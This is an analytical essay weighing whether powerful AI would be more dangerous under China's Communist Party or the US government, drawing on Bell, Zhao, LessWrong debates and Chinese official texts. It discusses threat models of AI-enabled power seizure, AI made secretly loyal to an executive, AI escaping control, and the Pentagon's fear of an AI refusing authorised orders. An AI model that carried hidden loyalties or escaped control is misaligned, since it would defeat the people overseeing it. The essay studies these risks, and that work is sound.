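Some defenders of the Chinese system think well-chosen leaders can govern better than elected ones, so they don't see the lack of elections as a defect. Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has taught in China for about twenty years, calls this political meritocracy. In his book *The China Model* (2015), he argued that a country should choose its top leaders for ability and virtue, after examinations and decades of testing in lower posts. Elected politicians answer to today's voters and tend to neglect people who have no vote, such as foreigners and future generations. This neglect would matter a great deal with powerful AI, because most of the people affected by early decisions might not be born yet.

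Bell also considers what abundance would be for in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (Bell, 2026). He writes that Marxists want machines to do the necessary work so that people can be creative, while Confucians want people to have more time for family and other close relationships. Both would welcome self-driving cars, because passengers could paint or talk. Confucians would be warier of robots that look after the elderly, and would accept AI teachers only where there were no human ones. Bell suggests making the care robots ugly so that nobody becomes attached to them. Many people outside China would find this future attractive, and it is more specific than most of what either side in the debate describes.

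Bell has never claimed that the party lives up to the ideal of meritocracy. Xi spent decades in county and provincial posts before he led the country, as Bell's model requires. But he was also the son of a revolutionary leader, and his purges have removed many people who rose through the same system. A meritocracy has to keep testing its leaders, and nobody in China is in a position to test Xi.

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, uses the ancient term tianxia, meaning "all under heaven", for a world order that includes every people and leaves nobody outside to be an enemy. In *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, he told the sociologist Sari Hanafi (2024) that such an order should seek what he calls Confucian improvement, in which one person may gain only if everybody else gains too. This is stricter than what economists call a Pareto improvement, which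 makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If powerful AI enriched a single owner and left everyone else as they were, it could be a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one.

The rule would block any change that left even one person without a gain, which makes it a demanding and perhaps impossible standard for sharing the gains from AI. It also offers the party little support. Asian Review of Books' *"Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance" by Zhao Tingyang* notes that Zhao gives China no special role in bringing about tianxia and doesn't explain how to achieve it. He told Hanafi that he was not sure China could be considered a model of it. A critic in China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025) thinks the Chinese state values the idea mainly as a way to discredit the American-led order.

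Zhao takes superintelligence seriously as a danger to human existence. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* reports that Zhao wants engineers to build in a device that destroys an AI if it tries to rewrite its own program. *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou's review of Zhao's 2022 book on AI, says he thinks only a tianxia system, with a global authority to limit dangerous conduct, could control capital and power well enough to manage such risks. Some group of people would have to run that authority, and they would be as hard to remove as any other holder of a decisive advantage.

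Zhao proposes choosing leaders through a "smart democracy". Each voter casts one vote for and one against, and the candidate with the largest margin of votes for over votes against wins. Someone with 41% for and 11% against would beat a rival with 51% for and 31% against, by a net 30 points to 20. A committee of respected scientists then approves or rejects the voters' choice, and Zhao imagines that super AI might one day help. The party does not let citizens choose national leaders by any kind of vote, so Zhao's scheme would give them far more power than they have now, though critics of the party could object to the committee's veto.

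### Who would correct a well-meaning ruler

Even if the party's leaders wanted the common good, they could still make mistakes as bad as the Great Leap Forward, although OscarD expects powerful AI to prevent another. In 1958 local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain from villages based on those reports. An AI that measured the crops from satellite images would have detected that the reports were false.

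Mao did receive warnings, though. In July 1959 his defence minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao purged Peng and pressed on, and the famine grew worse. An obedient AI could have given Mao the same warning, and he could have ignored it more easily than he removed Peng.

Experts can be wrong as well. In the late 1970s Song Jian, a leading missile scientist, used computer projections to argue that most couples should have only one child. He had the sort of reputation that Zhao would look for in a committee member. The party adopted the one-child policy in 1980, and officials enforced it with forced abortions and sterilisations. It kept the policy until 2015, years after Chinese demographers began warning about an ageing population.

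People lower down often see a mistake first, but they have good reasons to keep quiet. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* predicts that an official who found a fault in an AI project would ignore it or patch it over to avoid being known as a troublemaker. Anyone who did report it would have to tell superiors privately, because the state punishes people who go public, even when they are right.

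Mitchell Porter, another commenter under Tomás B.'s post, cites the mandate of heaven, the old Chinese doctrine that an oppressive ruler loses the right to rule and his subjects may then revolt. Porter thinks the modern equivalent is that the masses will force the party back on track if a leader becomes an unpopular dictator. The doctrine gave even emperors a reason to govern well, but it works only as long as a revolt could succeed.

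Wagner thinks that while AI is transforming the economy, voters' ability to change the government every few years matters more than how good the leaders are at the start. Some people in China agree. In 2020 the political theorist Ren Jiantao published three long essays on AI and government, one of which Reading the China Dream has translated. They are abstract and neutral, and Ren never mentions Xi. But Ownby, in *What Has Xi Jinping Wrought?*, reads them as arguing that the only real remedy for the risks of AI is fuller and better democracy.

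## The case that it matters little which government holds it

Some of the people who answered Tomás B. saw little difference between an American AI and a Chinese one. They gave three reasons. The first is that obedient superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, would turn whoever controlled it into a ruler, even in a democracy. The second is that it would change life so much that today's political differences would stop mattering. The third is that if nobody could control it, no government's aims would matter.

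The last reason contradicts the assumption behind the other two. A person can still accept all three, because AI will either obey someone or not, and which government holds it might matter little either way. Only the argument about vanishing politics is reassuring about the party. The others imply people should fear an American AI as well.

### How a democracy's controller could become a ruler

In the comments under *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, sanyer argued that nobody could make AGI serve democracy, because its arrival would probably destroy democracy from within. Democratic checks also depend on people who can refuse orders. American courts have no soldiers, and their rulings bind the president only because officials and officers follow them. Congress can refuse to pay for a policy, which works as long as the people carrying it out want wages. If obedient AI did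 the government's work, a president could ignore the courts and Congress without amending the constitution.

Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, suggested that a superintelligence might find a better way than elections to add up what people want, which would give them more influence than they have now. sanyer agreed that this was possible but thought the AI would more likely serve its creators. sanyer also doubted that anyone could define the democratic ideal, and cited Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem proves that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of fairness conditions. mako yass replied that the best methods would weigh how much each person cared about each outcome instead of using votes. The theorem is a weak reason for pessimism, since it applies to every existing democracy and some are much fairer than others. sanyer's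 better point is that whoever controlled the AI would have to choose to share it.

mako yass thought a secret seizure of power unlikely. A company that meant to keep AGI for itself would need a whole team of researchers willing to do something plainly illegal, each trusting the rest not to talk. A back door installed by a lone chief executive seemed more believable. sanyer answered that the researchers might themselves be AIs by then, and that an executive could order them to make later systems secretly loyal to him, citing a paper from the research group Forethought. Military leaders might not even need secrecy. They could argue that no commander can rely on a weapon that decides for itself when to disobey, and so obtain AI that follows orders it ought to refuse.

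For any of this to work, one group must control AI that is well ahead of everyone else's in the country, and must use it before others catch up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that no country is likely to keep a lead for long, because competitors will copy AGI as it develops. It notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But a short lead might be enough within a country. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and had removed every serious legal check on his power by August 1934.

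In the United States, several companies build AI of roughly similar strength, and none can give the others orders. A president who wanted to rule through AI would have to take over most of them, or ally with one and hold back the rest. Some commenters expect the government to do something like this. They compare powerful AI to the first nuclear bomb, which they cannot imagine the government leaving in a private company's hands. Rivalry between the companies would then no longer limit the president's power when that limit was most needed.

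The two countries would still start from different places, because obedient AI would strengthen a concentration of power that Xi already has, while an American president would have to take that power from people who hold it now and could fight back. Suppose, for illustration, that one-man rule would follow in nine cases out of ten with a Chinese AI and in three out of ten with an American one. Both figures would be alarming, but the difference would matter a great deal.

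### What the United States has done with AI so far

The essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 bases its argument on conduct. Its author started with the common Western view that the party was malign and must not win, but became much less sure of it. The author would probably still prefer an American victory, as a citizen of an American ally, but could see why much of the world might not. The author expected an oligarchy to capture the gains from AI in either country, though the American one would perhaps be somewhat less bad.

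The essay argues that people who would keep powerful AI from China because of how the party uses AI now have to show that Washington uses it much more responsibly. It argues that they can't, and accuses the White House of using AI to break international law, fight illegal wars and hack foreign governments and companies. It also says that the White House is open to AI-run mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it tried to harm an American company that had legitimate safety concerns.

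These charges are not equally strong. The administration denies that its wars are illegal. On surveillance and autonomous weapons, the main evidence is a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. This shows that the Pentagon wanted to keep both options open, but not that it has done either. The charge about harming a company is the best documented, and the courts have since examined it.

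Events in the United States since 2025 have added evidence both for and against this case. In 2025 the State Department began "Catch and Revoke", which uses AI to search foreign students' social media posts for grounds to cancel their visas. Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology*, a collection of legal commentary, includes a warning that the programme will deter people from speech that the constitution protects. The United States bombed Iran in June 2025, attacked Venezuela in January 2026 and went to war with Iran in February. Also in February, President Trump and his defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had refused to drop his concerns that the military could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply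 chain risk*. In August a federal judge in California found the label was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. In November voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress. The party took seven Senate seats from the Republicans, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates* (2026) attributes the result to high costs after the war and the president's tariffs. Within days Trump ordered a Justice Department investigation over threats to impeach him, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026).

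The essay is right that the American government will punish a company for resisting it. But the company sued, won one of its two cases and stayed in business, and voters then took Congress away from the president's party. No Chinese company could expect to win such a case, and Chinese voters have no election in which they could remove the ruling party from power.

The September ruling is still a bad sign for anyone counting on American checks. Huamani quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. A government is entitled to want equipment that works, but if it can drop any AI that might refuse an order, it will end up with AI that never refuses, which is the situation sanyer described.

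The essay also leaves out much of the evidence against the party. One reader pointed out that it barely considers whether the party would use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity. The author agreed, and said an earlier draft had covered the persecution of the Uyghurs but had become unwieldy. Jackson Wagner, who finds deep flaws in both governments, thinks the police state in Xinjiang goes beyond anything the United States has done to its own citizens. That is fair for recent decades, but not for the centuries when Americans enslaved millions of people and drove Native Americans off their land.

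Foreigners have reason to weigh a government's record differently than its citizens do. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and the United States has fought several in that time. An Iranian could reasonably fear the American government more, while a Uyghur who knew the same facts could reasonably fear the Chinese government more.

The essay cites a Gallup poll to suggest that most people in the world would be uncomfortable with either power winning. It quotes the figures correctly. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports surveys from more than 130 countries in 2025. The median approval rating was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's. Net approval, which is approval minus disapproval, was −1 for China and −15 for the United States, the lowest American figure on record. Gallup conducted the surveys before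 the war that began in February 2026.

But Gallup asked people to rate the two countries' leaders, not to choose who should control AI. Its medians also give small countries the same weight as large ones. Only 45% of countries had a negative view of both powers. Approval of American leadership has ranged from 30% under Trump to 49% under Barack Obama, while China's rating has changed little. Foreigners evidently notice who is president, which suggests many would care who was in office when the AI arrived.

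### Whether anyone could stop an abuse in time

Erich Grunewald, another commenter under Tomás B.'s post, replied most directly to people who see the two governments as equivalent. Americans have elections, independent courts, a free press and many nonprofits. Grunewald thinks these could improve regulation, encourage responsible decisions in a government project, or stop someone who tried to seize power with an early AGI. Chinese censorship would also make the world less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions, and Grunewald cites the party's suppression of information about the origins of covid as an example.

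One commenter objected that the two countries are equally opaque because leading AI companies publish little in either. That may be true of research papers, but an American engineer who sees something alarming can go to a newspaper or a senator, and the newspaper can print the story. Grunewald conceded that democracies can keep secrets too, citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project employed more than a hundred thousand people, and most Americans learned of it only after Hiroshima.

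All these checks take time. American voters choose a new House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. If AI went from useful to overwhelming within six months, there might be no election in between. With a slower transition, Wagner expects Americans to get a couple of chances to change direction before lock-in, while the Chinese might get none. Wagner also suggests that mass unemployment could turn the United States into a socialist state that still called itself capitalist, much as China stayed socialist in name after Mao. The election of November 2026 shows that voters can still punish a president's party, but Trump remains commander-in-chief until January 2029.

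Elections can also bring in leaders who care less about limits on their power. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thought earlier administrations might have kept acting democratically out of inertia, even with overwhelming AI. Ruthenis did not expect this of the Trump administration, which seemed much more willing to test what it could get away with. MichaelDickens strongly suspected that neither Trump nor Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would respect democracy if he controlled AGI. On this view, the answer to Tomás B. depends on who is in office. This is a reason not to trust a particular president, but it leaves open whether his successor would be safer than Xi's.

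Some people inside the American companies are worried too. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, calls harm to democracy one of the most important risks of AI and wishes that companies would put science, healthcare and education before weapons or spying. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. Competition between firms makes it harder for any one of them to dominate the country, but it also makes it easier for the government to find another supplier when one refuses.

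### Whether today's politics would still matter

Scott Alexander, an American blogger, argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) that people wrongly apply today's politics to a technological singularity, in which AI would pack thousands of years of progress into a few. In his view, Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared they would revolt. Nobody could revolt against the controller of a singularity, so Xi would have no reason for camps. Arguments about small businesses or racial inequality would also stop making sense, because anyone could have whatever they wanted built, or change their body at will. There would be so much wealth that dividing it would no longer seem important.

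Alexander's main condition is that the ruler is not "actively a sadist". The ruler also needs enough decency to leave people alone and to take a superintelligence's good advice. Alexander thought Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, would all meet these conditions.

Mitchell Porter made a similar argument in the LessWrong thread. On a scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein are close together, and a superintelligence is far above them. Porter suggested that political systems would look just as close together beside such a power, as "trivial reorderings of power relations" among nearly powerless beings. Neither the Communist Manifesto nor the Federalist Papers, which defended the American constitution, allowed for an agent with the power of a god. Porter therefore expected the accidents of culture and individual psychology to matter more than the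 system of government.

Porter's comparison is misleading about what people would lose, because a prisoner is just as confined when the jailer is a genius. If individual psychology matters so much, the system that selects the individual matters too. Competitive elections and promotion through the party both reward ambition, but they reward different kinds of people.

A related difficulty for Alexander's argument is that abundance settles quarrels over scarce things but doesn't satisfy rulers' desire for obedience, unity and correct belief. He accepts that some controversies would remain, including when people may have children and whether they may alter their own minds to never want to stop feeling pleasure. He would be content to leave such matters to China's legislature, the American constitution or Meta's corporate charter. But governments have handled such matters differently, as China's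 one-child policy shows.

As with lost moral progress, even a small loss adds up if it is permanent. Suppose life under one government would be 1% worse than under the other. Over a million years, that would equal losing ten thousand years of everything good in life. A commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* reports that people who dread a Chinese victory worry mainly about a much less valuable long-term future, and less about a higher risk that AI takes over. This reasoning makes the choice of government important, but it does not show which government would produce the better future.

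Alexander himself considered a controlled singularity unlikely. He thought AI would more probably spread as electricity and cars did, with every developed country getting it and no lasting winner. That is a good argument against panic about a race, but we can learn little from it about life under each government, since North and South Korea both have electricity and computers. Grunewald similarly argues that the realistic choice is usually between AGI in America alone and AGI in both countries a few months apart, and seldom between an American AGI and a Chinese one. If both countries have it, people in China will still be affected by how the party uses its own.

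In November 2025 Alexander gave the choice of government more weight, writing in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the more important AI turns out to be, the more it matters that "the free world get it first". He was asking whether safety rules would make America lose its lead, and concluded that their effect was too small to matter. Even so, his statement is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that a switch from one set of institutions to another would not matter much after a singularity.

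### If no government can control it

Vladimir_Nesov, another commenter on LessWrong, doubted that the intentions of the people in charge would make much difference, because the science of controlling AI is immature and no government seems willing to wait until it improves. The outcome would then be close to random, with about the same odds whoever developed the AI.

This is the strongest of the three arguments if its premise is true, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. But it requires the loss of control to be nearly complete and equally likely in either country. Governments may differ in how careful they are, and the party's fear of losing power might even make it the more careful one.

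Control could also fail only in part, so that an AI followed some of its owner's wishes and took the rest of its values from the text it was trained on. A commenter called Hyperion pointed out that Chinese developers probably need the English-language internet to gather enough text. A Chinese AI might therefore absorb much American thinking along with Marxism. The two countries' AIs could then be more alike than their governments, which would support the view that it matters little which government holds the AI. Each company would still try to train out whatever its government disliked, though.

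The danger of losing control of AI is also tied to the danger of tyranny. A leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the work of soldiers and officials while pushing aside the people who might have noticed it misbehaving. A country whose courts, legislators and engineers could still interfere would have a better chance of catching the problem. In China, the party would run the same risk without a coup if it replaced its own enforcers with machines, because there might be too few officers left to switch the machines off if they stopped obeying.

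## What Chinese leaders say they want from AI

The party's leaders have talked about AI a good deal, but one speech is weak evidence of what they want. Comparing what Xi and his ministers tell foreigners with what they tell their own officials is more useful. If Xi promised foreigners safe AI but never mentioned safety at home, the promise would probably be for show. Instructions to officials are stronger evidence, because some officials will carry them out.

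The speaker's rank also matters. Xi's words carry the most authority, and officials study them for instructions. A minister has less authority but gains some by writing in Qiushi, the party's main theory journal. Party members generally treat what appears there as a political guideline, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026).

### What Xi tells foreigners

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech to an international audience. He spoke as China's president, the title he uses with other countries, rather than as the party's general secretary. He asked all countries to take "a people-centered approach" and develop AI "for the positive and for good", according to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

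He recommended that countries share their innovations, keep AI secure, protect the variety of the world's cultures, and agree on common rules with an important role for the United Nations. On security, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, so that AI is "always under human control". He also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", and answered that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". That amounts to asking for obedient AI, but he didn't say who should give it orders.

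His most specific promises were to developing countries. Over five years China will offer them 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, set up AI centres with six regional groupings, and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. He also welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Outsiders can check whether China keeps these promises, and the weather warnings could save lives. But the training places come to only a thousand a year for the whole developing world, which a government could afford whatever it planned to do with powerful AI.

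The recommendation about culture is also political. Xi said AI should not undermine "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries". An earlier Chinese proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, is more explicit. Its Chinese text, 网信中国's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's internal affairs and "social system". In China the social system includes rule by the party, so the party was asking other governments to keep their AI from weakening its hold on power. The same wording would protect any other government equally well.

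In November 2026 Xi hosted the leaders of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, in Shenzhen. He told business executives there that China was a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for robots, self-driving cars and drone delivery (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). The next day he asked the other leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). The AI passage in those remarks covered growth, data and industry, but not human control of AI. He was addressing an economic forum, so the omission is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about control.

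### What leaders tell the party

In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. The Politburo holds these sessions about every six weeks, each on one subject. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the state news agency's report as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

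Most of the report is about economic and technological strength. Xi wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI", to make its own advanced chips and basic software, and to use AI to speed up research in every field of science. He also warned that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, as he did again in Shanghai fifteen months later. He ended by saying that AI could be a public good for all humanity and that China should help poorer countries build up their technology.

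A second session, in November 2025, dealt with what people read and write online. In CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), Xi says the party has strengthened "mainstream values, mainstream public opinion, and mainstream culture" on the internet. He wanted the Central Committee to have unified leadership of this work and bloggers to become "spreaders of positive energy". CSET concludes in its introduction that Xi seems to regard AI as more of a help than a threat to the party's control of the Chinese internet. This is the clearest sign from the top leadership that it wants AI partly to control speech, though the conclusion is CSET's, not Xi's.

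Xi also told officials at that session to use the internet to "comprehend the will of the people". A government could do this to find out which hospitals are failing or who is angry about them. Powerful AI would make both much easier, and the same system could do both.

The security services are more open about their fears. Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence and secret police service that has become more visible under Xi and apparently more influential (Greitens 2025). In April 2026, Chen published a long article in Qiushi on development and security, in which he named six kinds of threat, with foreign-backed subversion first (Trivium China, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026).

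In a translation of his article, Chen (2026) writes that hostile foreign forces are directly targeting the party's leadership and the socialist system. He discusses AI mainly as a contest between great powers, which he says has reached "close-quarters combat". He points to the American and Israeli war with Iran, in which AI helped identify targets and make decisions.

Chen wrote about AI itself on 13 September 2026, in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration. His list of six risks, reprinted by the financial site 金融界 in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), starts with political security, the party's term for protecting its own rule and ideology. Chen wrote that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June. He warned that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives could use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply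 and in bulk.

His other five risks were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign control of key technology, disruption of social governance, and AI in war. On cyberattacks, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. On leaks, he complained about Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. Much of the section on social governance covers concerns that a Western regulator might also raise, including biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when a machine makes a decision.

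The danger in Chen's first risk depends on what counts as a rumour, and in China the state decides that. Faked footage of a massacre could get people killed, and any government would want to stop it. But a true report of an official's corruption can also "incite confrontational sentiments", in his words, as translated in Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

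In an earlier article in the same journal, Chen called internet rumours the most prevalent hazard and mentioned AI-driven "cognitive warfare", as Liu reported in *From AI to to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. Jiang (2025) reported in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* that in September 2025 Chen called foreign suppression of Chinese technology the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. His ranking of threats therefore depends partly on his subject. It is also his job to look for threats, but he didn't invent the priority given to political security, which Xi's security doctrine treats as fundamental.

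The party talks about human welfare to its own officials as well as to foreigners. In the opening of the September article, translated in Cowhig's *2026* (2026), Chen sets out Xi's teaching on AI for officials. Chen writes that meeting people's hopes for a better life "should be the ultimate goal" of innovation, and that AI should help with problems in education and healthcare.

### Where the two sets of texts agree and differ

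| Subject | Xi to foreign guests, July 2026 | Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Chen to officials, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | AI is "a new engine of world economic growth" | Use AI to upgrade old industries and build new ones | Treat AI as a strategic industry |
| Control | Keep AI "always under human control" | Ensure "safety, reliability, and controllability" | Treat security as the baseline |
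| Self-reliance | Absent from his four recommendations | Master advanced chips and basic software | Rely on China's own strength |
| Rivalry | AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" | "Win superiority in the field of AI" | AI is a battleground for major powers |
| Threats to party rule | Absent from his four recommendations | Absent from the official report | First of six risks |
| Developing countries | Training, AI centres and weather warnings | Help them build up their technology | Help them close the "intelligence gap" |

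The texts agree most closely on growth and control. The party has also relayed Xi's Shanghai speech to readers at home, which it would have little reason to do if the speech were only for show. Two days after the conference, the state news agency Xinhua published a commentary, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). It quotes Xi on timely improvements to measures against loss of control and repeats his demand that AI stay under human control.

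People's Daily, the party's newspaper, was still using Xi's speech months later. *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), a November column on cybersecurity, opens with his question about machines that think. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), a column published on 1 December, quotes him in support of "safe and controllable" AI. Such columns have much less force than party directives, but officials learn from them which of the leader's phrases to use.

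Xi's statements on self-reliance agree less directly. He wants China to have its own chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. In Shanghai he spoke about open source and sharing, and asked countries not to overstretch "the national security concept", an evident reference to American limits on chip sales. Both positions would make China less dependent on the United States. His statements on rivalry are harder to reconcile because he told only the Politburo that China should win, although a country can cooperate with others and still try to lead.

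Political security is prominent only in texts written for readers at home, mainly those by the security minister, but the party doesn't hide it from foreigners. China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, covered Chen's September article in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The report begins with the "healthy and orderly development" of AI and reaches the direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security" in its eighth paragraph. Foreigners who read the whole report will learn what worries Chen, but will get a weaker sense of how important it is to him.

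What leaders say about AI seems to depend on the speaker's job and the subject of the meeting as much as on whether the audience is domestic or foreign. At the April 2025 session, Xi was addressing the most powerful people in the party, yet the published report doesn't mention rumours or subversion. Xi talks about growth when the subject is AI and about public opinion when the subject is the internet, while Chen talks about enemies. Leaders could sincerely hold all these aims at once. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) notes that Chen borrowed language from Xi's Shanghai speech, but still concludes that the party worries most about losing political control.

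The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as an editor's note in Webster and Loke's *Forum* points out. An American engineer who hears that China wants "safe" AI will think of accidents or of machines that disobey, but a Chinese official may mean national security, which by party doctrine includes the party's own rule.

"Controllable" is ambiguous as well. When Xi uses the word about chips, he means that foreigners can't interfere with the supply. For AI models, it means that people can stop them. The state can also control the people who build the models. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing's answer to a rogue AI could be to pull the plug, black out the internet and "haul in those responsible". Leaders who ask for controllable AI may want all three kinds of control, none of which protects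 the public from whoever is in control.

### Whether the leaders want superintelligence

None of these texts sets superintelligence as a goal. According to *Inside China's mind on AI*, an analysis for the news site Axios (VandeHei, 2026), Chinese officials care most about getting AI into every part of the economy, where they can monitor and steer it, while Americans want to build superior AI first. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan of March 2026, about five times as many as in the previous plan, and reports that China aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030.

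In Webster and Loke's DigiChina forum, several specialists drew similar conclusions from the April 2025 session. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the official report didn't mention large language models or AI agents, let alone AGI or superintelligence. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo, was an older type of AI researcher who worked on computer vision. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that Beijing thinks it can win the competition through adoption. Her evidence was that after ChatGPT appeared, the government improved access to data and computing power across the country instead of giving key resources to a few chosen AGI companies.

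Loke's evidence is better than Toner's, because money and chips are harder to disguise than words. But both observations are from spring 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since. Xi was asking about thinking machines by July 2026, and in November an essay in Qiushi warned that AI might escape human control. The party has evidently begun to consider much stronger AI, at least as a danger.

Another contributor to the forum, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, disagreed with people who think the party would never allow a superhuman AI because it couldn't control one. She thought Chinese policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI, as long as it helped the economy and had basic safety mechanisms. She noted that Xi had called for a "paradigm shift" in science, and that People's Daily had used the same phrase a month earlier when writing about redefining the limits of human wisdom.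 The phrase is weak evidence, since the newspaper also applied it to modernising old industries. But her general point is plausible, because a government that wants AI to make discoveries in every field of science wants something close to AGI.

Chinese companies have more ambitious goals for AI than the country's leaders express in their speeches. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that Moonshot has the same goal and that other Chinese laboratories talk about AI that improves itself. Chorzempa described himself as an outlier in taking this so seriously. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly,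 through robots that learn from the physical world, rather than through sudden, rapid advances in software.

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that they don't treat every advance as a step towards AGI, as many Americans do. If he is right, the leaders may have no settled plan for an AI far stronger than today's. They would probably start by using it in existing programmes. One of these, AI Plus, has separate headings for public welfare and governance. According to Cowhig, the welfare heading includes medical diagnosis and care of the elderly, and the governance heading includes law enforcement and the governance of cyberspace.

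The absence of a plan is only mildly reassuring. Chinese leaders could gradually build a system of permanent control without ever deciding to, as each ministry asked for more capable tools. They could just as easily end up with much better healthcare in the same way. Their statements about today's AI suggest that both would happen, but don't show how far they would take either once the technology allowed it.

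### How much the words prove

Party documents are better evidence than a politician's campaign speech because officials have to act on them, and those who want promotion try to show that they have listened. In April 2025 Xi asked for faster work on AI laws. That October the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law, which according to Xinhua brought AI into the country's cybersecurity legislation. Work on the revision had begun years earlier, so Xi's request may not have caused it, but the revision was consistent with what he asked for.

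Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, doubted in DigiChina's forum that the April 2025 session would speed up safety rules much, since the agencies that write standards already had detailed plans. They also pointed out that Xi had not named the risks he meant. An official told to prevent "unprecedented risks" could comply by testing models for dangerous behaviour or by deleting more posts.

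The texts are least informative about what leaders would do if their aims conflicted. According to CSET, Xi told officials at the November 2025 session, in a single sentence, to uphold the party's leadership and to put the people first. The party holds that these aims never conflict, because it represents the people. Nothing in the speeches indicates that Xi would accept the advice if an AI told the Politburo that a free press would make people happier and richer, and Chen's article suggests that the Ministry of State Security would treat the proposal as an attack.

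A five-year plan is also a set of instructions for the present. It helps predict what officials will do over the next five years, but it is a poor guide to what a ruler would want if powerful AI meant he no longer needed economic growth to stay in power.

Silence on a subject is even weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Chen's list of six risks in September did not include AI escaping human control. The next day, Martin reports, the Cyberspace Administration issued a framework for governing AI that named "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is only guidance, but it shows that a risk missing from one minister's list may still concern the state. Martin also notes that Chen wrote about cyberattacks without mentioning China's own, which Beijing routinely denies.

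The party has kept a large weapons programme secret before. Mao had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" since 1946, but in January 1955 he and other leaders secretly decided to build one, and China tested it in 1964. Anyone relying on Mao's public remarks in the late 1950s would have badly underestimated how much he wanted the bomb. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would give them a decisive advantage would have a similar reason to keep quiet. They would find it harder to hide the chips, the power stations and the disappearance of engineers from public view, so a lack of these signs would be better evidence that they were not pursuing superintelligence than their failure to mention it in speeches.

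### Texts that would change the reading

A text is more informative if a ruler who didn't mean it would be reluctant to publish it, so another speech about AI for the people would add little. The Central Committee could, for example, let citizens sue the police over their use of AI and order party bodies to obey the courts' rulings. It could also guarantee every household a fixed share of the income from AI, under a law that officials could not suspend for people whose opinions they disliked. So far Xi has offered neither of these commitments, either of which would give people something to hold the party to.

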